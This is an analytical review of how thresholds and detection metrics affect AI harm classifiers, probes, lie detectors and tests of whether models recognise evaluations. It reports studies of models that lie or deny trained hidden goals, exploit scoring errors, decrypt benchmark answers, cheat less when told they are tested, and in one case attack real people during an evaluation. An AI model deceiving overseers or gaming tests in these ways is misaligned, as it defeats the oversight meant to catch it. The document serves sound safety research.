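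If a score is an accurate probability of harm, the same rule flags a message when the score exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. The usual threshold of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad, while the threshold should be about 0.01 if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. But the probability has to be accurate for the traffic being classified. A message that is correctly scored 0.5 on a balanced test, where half the messages are harmful, has only about a 0.1% chance of being harmful in traffic where one message in 1,000 is.

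*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two other rules. The first picks the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the equal-variance model, this puts c at 0. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, that is the best choice only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The second rule sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful text. It misses no harmful text in the sample, but a single one with an unusually low score can make the classifier flag many harmless texts.

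### The same accuracy with different discrimination

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice or a probability instead of text. One test used 14,123 social-media posts from the HateXplain dataset, about 42% of them offensive. In the choice format, a model picks one of two labels, and in the probability format, it estimates the chance that a post is offensive, which a threshold of 0.5 converts to a label. For this dataset, they report AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, only for the probability format. The last two rows are simple rules for comparison.

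| System | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, choice | 4% | 72.3% | 6.1% | 59.6% | 11.3% | – |
| Jev, choice | 74% | 51.2% | 90.7% | 59.8% | 65.5% | – |
| Laya, probability | 60.8% | 48.5% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 57.3% | .604 |
| Jev, probability | 81.1% | 49.0% | 94.4% | 56.3% | 64.5% | .749 |
| Laya, probability, with examples | 97.4% | 42.5% | 98.4% | 43.3% | 59.3% | .515 |
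| Flag nothing | 0% | – | 0% | 58% | 0% | .500 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 42% | 100% | 42% | 59% | .500 |

In the choice format, Laya had the highest precision of any system on this dataset but missed 94% of the offensive posts. Jev had almost the same accuracy, although it flagged about 20 times as many posts. In the probability format, accuracy was 56.1% for Laya and 56.3% for Jev, both worse than flagging nothing. Laya could hardly tell offensive posts from the others. Jev had a much higher AUC, but its threshold was badly placed. In the equal-variance model, the best threshold would give Jev an accuracy of about 69% and Laya about 60%.

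F1 can improve while discrimination gets worse. When Mazzoni and Failla gave Laya five similar posts with their correct labels, its F1 rose from 57.3% to 59.3%, but its AUC fell from .604 to .515, close to guessing. A system that flagged every post would also get an F1 of 59.3%. On posts from the social network Bluesky, similar examples raised Laya's AUC from .658 to .723 but lowered its accuracy from 62.2% to 50.5%. The examples improved Laya's discrimination, but accuracy alone doesn't show this because they also made 0.5 a poor threshold.

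### Scores with nothing between zero and one

A service can improve a badly placed threshold only if the scores between the extremes carry information. Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and by the time they reach it they assign nearly all the probability to one answer. Na compared ResponseGuard, which scores without reasoning, with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which reasons first. Their F1 scores on harmful replies were similar, at 77.3% and 76.6%. But 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL-3B's scores were at zero or one, and when Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless items, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

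Tied scores can explain a loss of that size. Suppose a guard model flags 10% of harmless texts and gives every flagged text a score of 1. To reach a false-alarm rate of 1%, the service must drop nine-tenths of the false alarms. Because the scores are tied, it can only drop flags at random, so it also loses nine-tenths of its hits. Such a guard model effectively has only one usable operating point.

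Ovalle and colleagues found the same weakness in larger models. Iris Content Guard and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had nearly the same F1 on harmful requests (88.8% and 88.5%). But when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The gap may differ elsewhere, because Iris's developers ran the comparison on their own benchmark, with the safety policy they had trained it on. On public benchmarks that they filtered to fit the policy, the best reasoning model had a slightly higher average F1 than Iris. Still, DeepSeek's result shows that a high F1 at the default threshold doesn't guarantee good detection at a strict one.

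The missing detail is hard to recover. Rescaling the scores can make them more accurate as probabilities, but it doesn't change their order. Hu's rescaling reduced the calibration error of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict. Averaging several verdicts on the same text might produce intermediate scores, but when Na had the reasoning guard rewrite its reasoning, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, so most of the averages would still be zero or one.

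### When the model changes and the threshold does not

Some guards are probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations. Updating the main model can change those activations even if the probe stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on open models of up to nine billion parameters and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated versions of the models.

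Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions produced the largest change. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and the hit rate from 39.6% to 79.1%, while AUC fell only from .917 to .911. The criterion c fell from 1.29 to 0.11, and sensitivity d' fell from 2.06 to 1.84. An update from one instruction-following Mistral model to the next had the opposite effect. The hit rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and the false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous value, but AUC fell only from .978 to .973.

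Across 18 comparisons, false alarms at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. AUC changed by at most .0058, and published AUC-based criteria for spotting outdated probes flagged none of the 18. An update that adds the same amount to every score keeps their order, and therefore AUC, the same, but it can move harmless prompts across the threshold. The spread of the scores also changed in these updates. In a second set of comparisons, Shire and Kim could account for the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases using the average and spread of the harmless scores, and in 73.0% using the average alone.

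If the company has kept the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold, it can easily fix the problem by running them through the new model and resetting the threshold. This requires no new labels. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested it, the false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. In the first Mistral example the hit rate was then 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update, so the update had slightly reduced discrimination at that false-alarm rate.

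Tests on ordinary harmless prompts can still miss problems. When Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms on ordinary prompts rose by 17%, but false alarms on XSTest's harmless questions, which contain alarming words, more than doubled. It is also unclear how often routine updates cause large shifts. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first nine comparisons, which Shire and Kim chose without a rule fixed in advance. Nearly all of those nine involved replacing a base model with an instruction-following one, which is a bigger change than most version updates.

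### A false-alarm rate of 50% that was really 1.5%

A published false-alarm rate can also be wrong because of how the software calculates it. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, re-examined DonkeyRail, a public set of 21 classifiers that flag an AI agent's reply when it copies too much from emails the agent has read. Such copying can be a sign of a self-replicating malicious prompt. One classifier had a reported false-alarm rate of 50.0% at a threshold of 0.5. Xiao counted the verdicts directly and found 23 false alarms among 1,500 harmless replies, or 1.5%.

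The software had estimated the false-alarm rate from the ROC curve instead of counting false alarms. This classifier makes a single cut on one measure of similarity, so it can give only two scores, and the curve has a point for each. The false-alarm rate is 1.5% when the threshold is the high score and 100% when it is the low score, because the classifier then flags everything. The software drew a straight line between these points and read off a rate of about 50% for a threshold of 0.5, which is about halfway between the two scores. The actual rate is 1.5% for any threshold above the low score and up to the high one.

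The same mistake affected all 21 classifiers, but it matters most when there are large gaps between scores, as there are for a reasoning guard. For a classifier that combines three measures of similarity into a finer-grained score, the reported rate was 2.2% and the true rate was 1.9%. Its reported AUC of .998 was correct.

Even a correctly counted false-alarm rate depends on which harmless texts are in the test. Xiao tested the three-measure classifier on 192 new replies that one model had written to legitimate requests. The classifier flagged 70 of them (36%), including 68 of the 96 replies to requests to quote an email or reuse a template, but none of the 48 ordinary acknowledgements. Xiao then raised the threshold until the classifier flagged none of a separate set of 192 legitimate replies. At that threshold, it still flagged 15 of the original 192, whose requests and source emails followed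 different templates from those in the separate set.

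## Can AI lie detectors tell lies from truth, or do they favour one verdict?

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths, and they tend to believe what others tell them. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined many experiments and found an average accuracy of 54%. People correctly judged 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. If "lie" is the positive answer, these rates give a d' of 0.20 and a c of 0.18. The positive c reflects truth bias, a tendency to judge statements honest whether or not they are. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, explain this bias with truth-default theory, in which people assume honesty because lies are rare and become suspicious only when something prompts them to.

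Truth bias makes accuracy depend on the share of statements that are honest. The 54% accuracy applies to an even mix of truths and lies. The same people would be right 59.6% of the time if 90% of the statements were honest, and 48.4% of the time if 10% were.

### Language models as judges of people

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested whether psychological theories of lying help language models judge whether people are lying. They took 700 statements from five collections: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court transcripts, and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) judged every statement twice under each of seven theories, once with only the theory's core principles and once with six relevant passages from its literature. Accuracy was 54.5%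 with the passages and 54.6% without them.

Across the theories, accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%, while the share of "truth" verdicts ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. The table converts the accuracies on truths and lies into d' and c. The last three columns cover only the hotel reviews, which the models judged here without the extra passages.

| Theory | Accuracy | "Truth" verdicts | d' | c | Hotel reviews: accuracy | Hotel reviews: d' | Hotel reviews: c |
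|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 58.8% | 46.9% | 0.50 | −0.13 | 70.6% | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Truth-default theory | 57.9% | 88.1% | 0.07 | 1.17 | 51.6% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Verifiability approach | 55.2% | 32.2% | 0.51 | −0.53 | 71.9% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Ekman's leakage approach | 53.2% | 55.7% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 63.0% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Four-factor theory | 53.2% | 58.3% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 60.5% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
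| Information manipulation theory | 52.7% | 68.2% | −0.04 | 0.48 | 56.4% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 50.9% | 58.9% | −0.04 | 0.23 | 57.4% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Truth-default theory gave the second-highest overall accuracy but a d' close to zero. It made the models answer "truth" nearly every time. A judge that always answered "truth" would have been right about the 59.4% of statements that were honest, a higher accuracy than the models reached under any of the theories.

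The overall d' values are unreliable too, because they pool collections on which the models had different biases. Under Ekman's approach, which looks for signs of hidden emotion, the models without the passages labelled 4% of the honest hotel reviews as lies, but 72% of the honest cheating interviews. Those interviews supply 38% of the honest statements and only 8% of the lies, so they greatly raise the pooled false-alarm rate and hardly affect the hit rate. As a result, the overall d' is 0.11, although d' for the hotel reviews alone is 1.2.

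The hotel reviews allow a cleaner comparison because half of them are honest. Accuracy on them varies by 20 percentage points between theories, mainly because the criterion (c) differs, while d' is between 0.9 and 1.3 for all seven. The largest values of c are rough, since under truth-default theory the models called only one honest review a lie in 400 judgements. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for choosing a verdict when evidence was lacking, not better evidence. The hotel reviews support that conclusion more clearly than the overall accuracies do.

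Even a d' of about 1 may not mean that the models can detect lies. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) note in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* that some datasets take honest reviews from real sources and commission the fake ones separately, so the two sets may differ in more than honesty. Their own dataset avoids this problem. Volunteers argued for a given claim and reported what they believed, and an argument counts as deceptive if the writer believed the opposite. For example, if someone who thinks that camels store water in their humps argues that the humps contain fat, the argument is true but counts as deceptive.

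The direction of the models' bias depended on the prompt and on their size. With a simple prompt, four small models mostly answered "truthful". When told to reason step by step, small models shifted towards "deceptive", Mistral-7B most of all. Two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, favoured "truthful" under every prompt. Discrimination hardly improved. On the new collection, the best F1 scores were mostly between .53 and .57, compared with about .50 for guessing. With one step-by-step prompt, a model scored .73, but largely by calling every text deceptive. Mistral's explanations suggest that it often confused honesty with accuracy. For example, it judged a deceptive argument about camels truthful because the information in it was correct.

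A model's bias can also depend on the kind of statement it judges. Markowitz and Levine summarise 2025 experiments in which they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash different personas, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate. The personas made no meaningful difference to accuracy or bias. But the model leaned towards "truth" when it judged opinions about friends and strongly towards "lie" when it watched videos of interviews about cheating.

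A human reviewer will not necessarily correct these biases. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people statements along with verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People departed further from verdicts given with higher confidence, especially when the verdict was "deceptive". Their involvement either did not change the detector's performance or made it worse.

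### Probes and follow-up questions

When an AI model is the one lying, researchers can also examine its internal activations. A linear probe turns a list of activations, h, into a single score:

score = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. Researchers usually tell the model to be honest in some conversations and to deceive in others, then fit the weights so that lies score higher than honest replies.

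Another approach is to ask the model "Did you lie?" after its reply. The answer alone is weak evidence, because a model that has just lied can lie again. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, instead train a probe on the model's activations as it answers yes or no. In some training examples the model is told to lie and then confess, and in others to lie and then deny it, so the probe cannot separate lies from honest replies by the word "yes" or "no" alone. An older method asks 50 unrelated yes/no questions after the reply and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

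All these detectors need a threshold, and the choice of threshold can make the same detector look weak or nearly perfect. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a probe on replies that either repeated or contradicted facts in the prompt. On similar replies, the probe caught 35% of the lies when they allowed no false alarms and 99.8% when they allowed a false-alarm rate of 25%.

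A mistake in setting the threshold seems to have inflated one of the best-known results in this field. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe, often called the Apollo probe, caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and matched that result only when they copied an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores across each reply, so the threshold should be the average that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the threshold corrected, the hit rate on a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

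The fall means the corrected threshold was higher, so more than 1% of ordinary replies must have exceeded the old one. Short replies could explain this. Suppose 30 of 1,000 ordinary replies are five tokens long and score high, while the other 970 are 200 tokens long and score low. The short replies contain less than 0.1% of the tokens, so they barely affect the pooled threshold. That threshold can then flag all 30, giving a false-alarm rate of at least 3%. In the equal-variance model, a probe that catches 73.2% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch 96% at a rate of about 12%.

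### Lies on request and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models, which they instructed either to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie. They used 64 prompts of each kind and kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The detectors were the Apollo probe, the "Did you lie?" probe, the unrelated questions and a judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the reply and any written reasoning but not the instructions. The table gives the balanced accuracy for six of the models, where guessing would score 0.50.

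| Model | Apollo probe | "Did you lie?" probe | Unrelated questions | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The judge was close to chance on Llama 3.3 70B, probably because that model doesn't write out its reasoning. Without that reasoning, the judge saw only a wrong answer, which could have been an honest mistake.

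A lie that a model tells on request may differ from one that it has learned to tell. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to behave in some hidden way and deny it. One version treats the user as a woman but claims not to know the user's gender. To check that it believed the user was a woman, they kept only replies in which its written reasoning showed that belief. They also gave it new tasks that the belief would affect, such as translating a sentence into French, where the verb form can depend on the speaker's gender. The gender versions of Qwen 3.5 assumed the trained gender in 60% of these tasks, and those of Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%.

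The controls were questions in the same format on topics where the model had no secret, such as whether it knew the user's age. An honest "no" to these looks much like the lie about gender, so a detector that flagged every denial would produce false alarms on the controls.

Performance fell sharply on these trained lies. The table gives medians, first for lies that the corresponding untrained models told on request and then for trained lies. The last column estimates the highest balanced accuracy that any threshold could give on the trained lies, assuming equal variances.

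| Detector | On request: balanced accuracy | On request: AUC | Trained: balanced accuracy | Trained: AUC | Trained: best possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

On trained lies, the "Did you lie?" probe and the Apollo probe had equal AUCs, but the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell nearly to chance while the "Did you lie?" probe's stayed somewhat higher. Most of that gap therefore comes from their thresholds. Cooney and colleagues had set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies from another dataset. In the equal-variance model, a detector with an AUC of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches only about 9% of lies, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. AUC dropped for all three detectors, so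 discrimination did fall, but balanced accuracy exaggerates the loss for the Apollo probe.

The judge model did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues caution that this is partly because their method of verifying beliefs selected lies that were visible in the model's reasoning, which the judge reads.

They also found that asking a model about its secrets can produce false confessions. They put the same yes/no questions to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and to a version trained to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers. For 11 questions, the correct answer was "yes" for the trained version and "no" for the ordinary one. The trained version said "yes" to three of them and the ordinary version to four. The ordinary version also said that it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective". Without the ordinary model as a control, an auditor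 might have taken the trained model's three confessions as evidence that it was reporting honestly on itself.

### A false statement is not always a lie

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Truth and belief can combine in four ways:

| | The model believes the statement | The model believes the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Honest truth | Accidental truth, told to deceive |
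| The statement is false | Honest mistake | Lie |

If a test compares only truthful answers with lies, a detector that reacts to any false statement can get a perfect score. Including honest mistakes as a control would expose this flaw. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. This rule keeps honest mistakes out of the lie category. Cooney and colleagues removed them from the trivia test by dropping questions that the model got wrong under a neutral prompt. That makes the labels cleaner, but the test then can't show how often a detector would mistake an honest error for a lie.

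Checking a model's belief under a neutral prompt also assumes that the model still holds that belief under the prompt that produced the apparent lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give an example where this seems to fail. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed. If so, a tester who labelled "I am Qwen" a lie would wrongly count it as an error when a detector classified the statement as honest.

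Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a response is a lie. One widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and gaze, as a novel would, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. They consider written reasoning a useful source of labels, but it reveals only the lies that a model mentions there. A detector could do well on those lies by reacting to talk of deception, yet miss lies that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning.

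Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing. They gave three models personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, then collected false answers from the personas and true answers from the ordinary assistant. The "Did you lie?" probe separated Llama 3.3 70B's false answers from its true ones with an AUC of .901.

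However, all the false answers followed a persona prompt and all the true ones followed an assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. To control for this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt. The probe's AUC fell to .328, so it usually rated the false answer as more honest than the true one. The AUC of another probe, trained on Cundy and Gleave's data, fell only from .906 to .901.

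The failing probes may have learned to detect disobedience. In their training data, lying often goes with breaking the usual rule to be honest, but a model playing a flat-earther also breaks a rule when it says that the Earth is round. In another test, the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it. With Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe partly on examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, so true answers were disobedient. The new probe reached .976 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. They also left out questions that the models got wrong, so the new probe's false-alarm rate on honest mistakes is unknown.

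Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, respond to Smith and colleagues by setting aside the intention to deceive and looking only for statements that a model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model states it once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model's training required learning it. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, mostly ones that clearly established the fact, then tested them on models trained to have hidden goals.

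The study's most informative comparison uses two models that deny having the same goal, where one is lying and the other is honest. With the reasoning removed, the two conversations have the same structure, so nothing in the text shows which denial is the lie. The best probe had an AUC of .995, with a hit rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. A probe might have responded to some unrelated difference between the two models, so it matters that probes also distinguished a model's real goal from other goals, with an AUC of up to .997.

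Hollinsworth and colleagues often correct for context by asking whether the model responded truthfully and having the probe score the exchange twice, once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No". Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both equally, much as reversing a question cancels a preference for "yes". They report that their probes work well in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes did poorly, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to those probes. But the hidden-goal labels depend on knowing what each model learned in training. An auditor who suspects an unintended goal would have no such labels for checking the probe or setting its threshold.

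## Do models recognise tests, or call most things tests?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently than in ordinary use. It might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing real seems to be at stake. It might also exploit the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised the benchmark it was taking, a set of hard web searches, and decrypted the answers.

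In a test that tempted models to cheat, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% and 53%). peralice calls these results very tentative. By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was testing made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The line about agent behaviour may have worked on Fable 5.2 because it hinted at the objective. Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model look safer, since all six models in the OpenAI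 study did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

### Mentioning a test and answering a question about one

Testers can search a model's reasoning and replies for spontaneous mentions of testing, or they can show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from an evaluation. The two methods can give different results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran scenarios in which models could sabotage AI safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Yet Opus was slightly better at distinguishing these scenarios from real work when the researchers asked it directly, so its lower rate of mentions doesn't mean it was worse at recognising tests.

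A model that mentions a test may also not believe it is in one. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. The absence of any mention is weak evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test, since its full reasoning may be hidden. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, for example, but the researchers couldn't see all of its reasoning.

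A model's answers to direct questions may not match what guides its actions. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

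### What does a rate of 96% show?

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), includes this figure but no corresponding rate for transcripts of real use. Without that rate, 96% is a hit rate with no false-alarm rate, and it could come from a model that distinguishes tests from real use or from one that calls most things tests.

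The table shows three possibilities in the equal-variance model. The last column estimates how far a test would understate misbehaviour in real use.

| Real-use cases in which the model suspects a test | d' | c | AUC | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0 | −1.75 | .50 | 0 points |
| 50% | 1.75 | −0.88 | .89 | 12 points |
| 5% | 3.40 | −0.05 | .99 | 25 points |

To get the last column, suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate t when it suspects a test and at a rate r when it doesn't. Its rate of misbehaviour is H·t + (1 − H)·r in tests and FA·t + (1 − FA)·r in real use, so the difference is

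real-use rate − test rate = (H − FA) × (r − t)

The table sets r and t to 34% and 7%, the cheating rates from the Fable 5.2 experiment. These values are only illustrative, because the experiment grouped the rates by whether the prompt included the added line, not by what the model believed.

A model that suspects a test everywhere is just as suspicious in real use, so its suspicion doesn't make tests unrepresentative. Souly and colleagues similarly argue that if the task itself causes the suspicion, and the same tasks appear in real use, the model will probably be suspicious there too and the test will still be a reasonable guide.

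### EvalDetectBench

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how well models recognise tests. They asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from evaluations. The AUC reached .83 overall and .95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

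*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 413 evaluation transcripts from 29 benchmarks and 333 transcripts of real use, called deployment transcripts. Twelve models acted as judges, answering up to five two-way questions about each transcript. A judge's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that meant "evaluation". The AUC ranged from .76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to .89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models did better within each company's family, with OpenAI's rising from .78 to .80 and then .83. Four open-weight models had AUCs between .78 and .81.

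These judges clearly do better than guessing, but part of their success could come from cues that have little to do with testing. Ordinary chats make up 76% of the evaluation transcripts and 56% of the deployment ones, and the rest are agentic. A judge that called every chat an evaluation and every agentic transcript real would get an AUC of .60. Some of the labels are also doubtful. The deployment set includes 20 conversations from an Anthropic red-teaming collection, in which people probed a model for harmful answers. A judge that called those conversations tests would be marked wrong.

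The choice of questions also matters. Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues wrote a pool of 20 questions and chose a separate set for each judge. They tried every combination of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the one with the highest AUC. With 21,699 combinations to choose from, the best one could have scored highest largely by luck, but the chosen sets also did well on transcripts that weren't used to select them. The gain over the older questions was between 0 and .08, depending on the judge.

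GPT-5.4's answers show how much the wording of a question can matter. The model judged transcripts from two benchmarks, one on software engineering and one on professional work. When asked whether the likely motivation was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance, it chose "measure performance" for at most 5% of the transcripts. When asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from real use, it chose the benchmark for more than 89%. Depending on which question they used, a tester could report that GPT-5.4 almost never recognises these tests or that it nearly always does.

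### Who wrote the transcript?

The evaluation transcripts mostly contain the judge's own responses, while the deployment transcripts contain responses from many other models. To measure the effect of authorship, Li and colleagues had six models each judge real coding sessions involving six models. The average score was .41 for sessions with Claude, .53 for GPT and .60 for Gemini, and the order hardly depended on which model judged. Authorship explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

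About half of the answers in this experiment were "evaluation", and all of those were false alarms. On many of the benchmarks, three of the leading judges gave real evaluations an average score above .83. The two results come from different questions, and the first result covers only coding sessions, but together they suggest that models can tell tests from real use to some extent and also lean strongly towards calling things tests. The judges also differed in how often they raised false alarms. The judge's identity explained 27% of the variation, more than twice as much as the author's identity.

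Writing style seems to cause most of the author effect. When the researchers kept only the user's first message and the original model's reply, Claude's transcripts looked the least like tests. When each judge wrote its own reply to the same message, the messages from Claude's users looked the most like tests. Regenerating the last few messages of a full transcript didn't remove the effect. Even after a judge had rewritten nine messages, the original author explained 9.9% of the variation.

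This can distort comparisons between judges. A Claude judge, for example, would compare its own test transcripts, whose style makes them look real, with deployment transcripts by Gemini, whose style makes them look like tests. Its AUC would be too low. Li and colleagues correct for this by sorting the deployment transcripts into groups by the family of the model that wrote them and by whether they are chats or agentic. They then adjust each deployment score:

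harmonised score = own mean + own SD × (score − group mean) / group SD

corrected score = 0.9 × score + 0.1 × harmonised score

The "own" mean and standard deviation (SD) come from deployment transcripts written by the judge's own family. The correction raised the AUC of six leading judges by .03 to .07 and brought it closer to the value from own-family transcripts alone. The rank correlation with the own-family ranking rose from .83 to .89. With six judges, a single swap between two adjacent ranks could account for that rise.

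The correction may work mainly by breaking ties. With at most five questions, different scores are at least 0.2 apart, so a 10% adjustment will almost never change their order. But AUC counts a tie as half a success, and the correction can turn that into a full success. Suppose an evaluation and a deployment transcript both score 1, the deployment group has a mean of 0.6, the judge's own family has a mean of 0.4, and both SDs are 0.4. The correction lowers the deployment score to 0.98, which breaks the tie. If 80% of evaluation transcripts and 15% of deployment transcripts had the top score, breaking all the ties between them in the judge's favour would raise the AUC by .06.

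This would also explain why the ranking improved with the first 5% of adjustment and then stayed the same up to about 45%. The ties break according to a deployment transcript's group, not anything the judge noticed in it, so the corrected AUC is doubtful as a measure of discrimination. Li and colleagues also recommend a simpler remedy, using deployment transcripts from the judge's own family. The range of .76 to .89 is from before the correction.

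### Two transcripts side by side

Souly and colleagues used better-matched transcripts. They took logs of AISI staff using Claude Code, a coding assistant, and had a language model summarise each task. They then ran the same tasks in a simulation, where another model played the user and produced the tool outputs. The judge saw a real session and a simulated one together and chose which was more likely to be an evaluation.

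In this forced choice, a model can't raise its score by habitually answering "evaluation", and using the same tasks removes most differences in subject matter. Accuracy on these ordinary tasks was close to chance. Most of the models scored below 50%, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, reached 62% (d' = 0.43).

The researchers put the two transcripts in random order, so a preference for the first or second could only have pushed accuracy toward chance, hiding some real discrimination. But when the models judged sessions one at a time, where order can't matter, they were also about as likely to call a real session an evaluation as a simulated one. The near-chance result is therefore probably not just a position effect.

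Surface cues may still have affected the scores, because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge's simulated sessions contained its own responses. Opus 4.5 could have reached 62% partly by noticing a difference in style between the two models. A cue can also mislead a judge, which might explain some of the scores below 50%.

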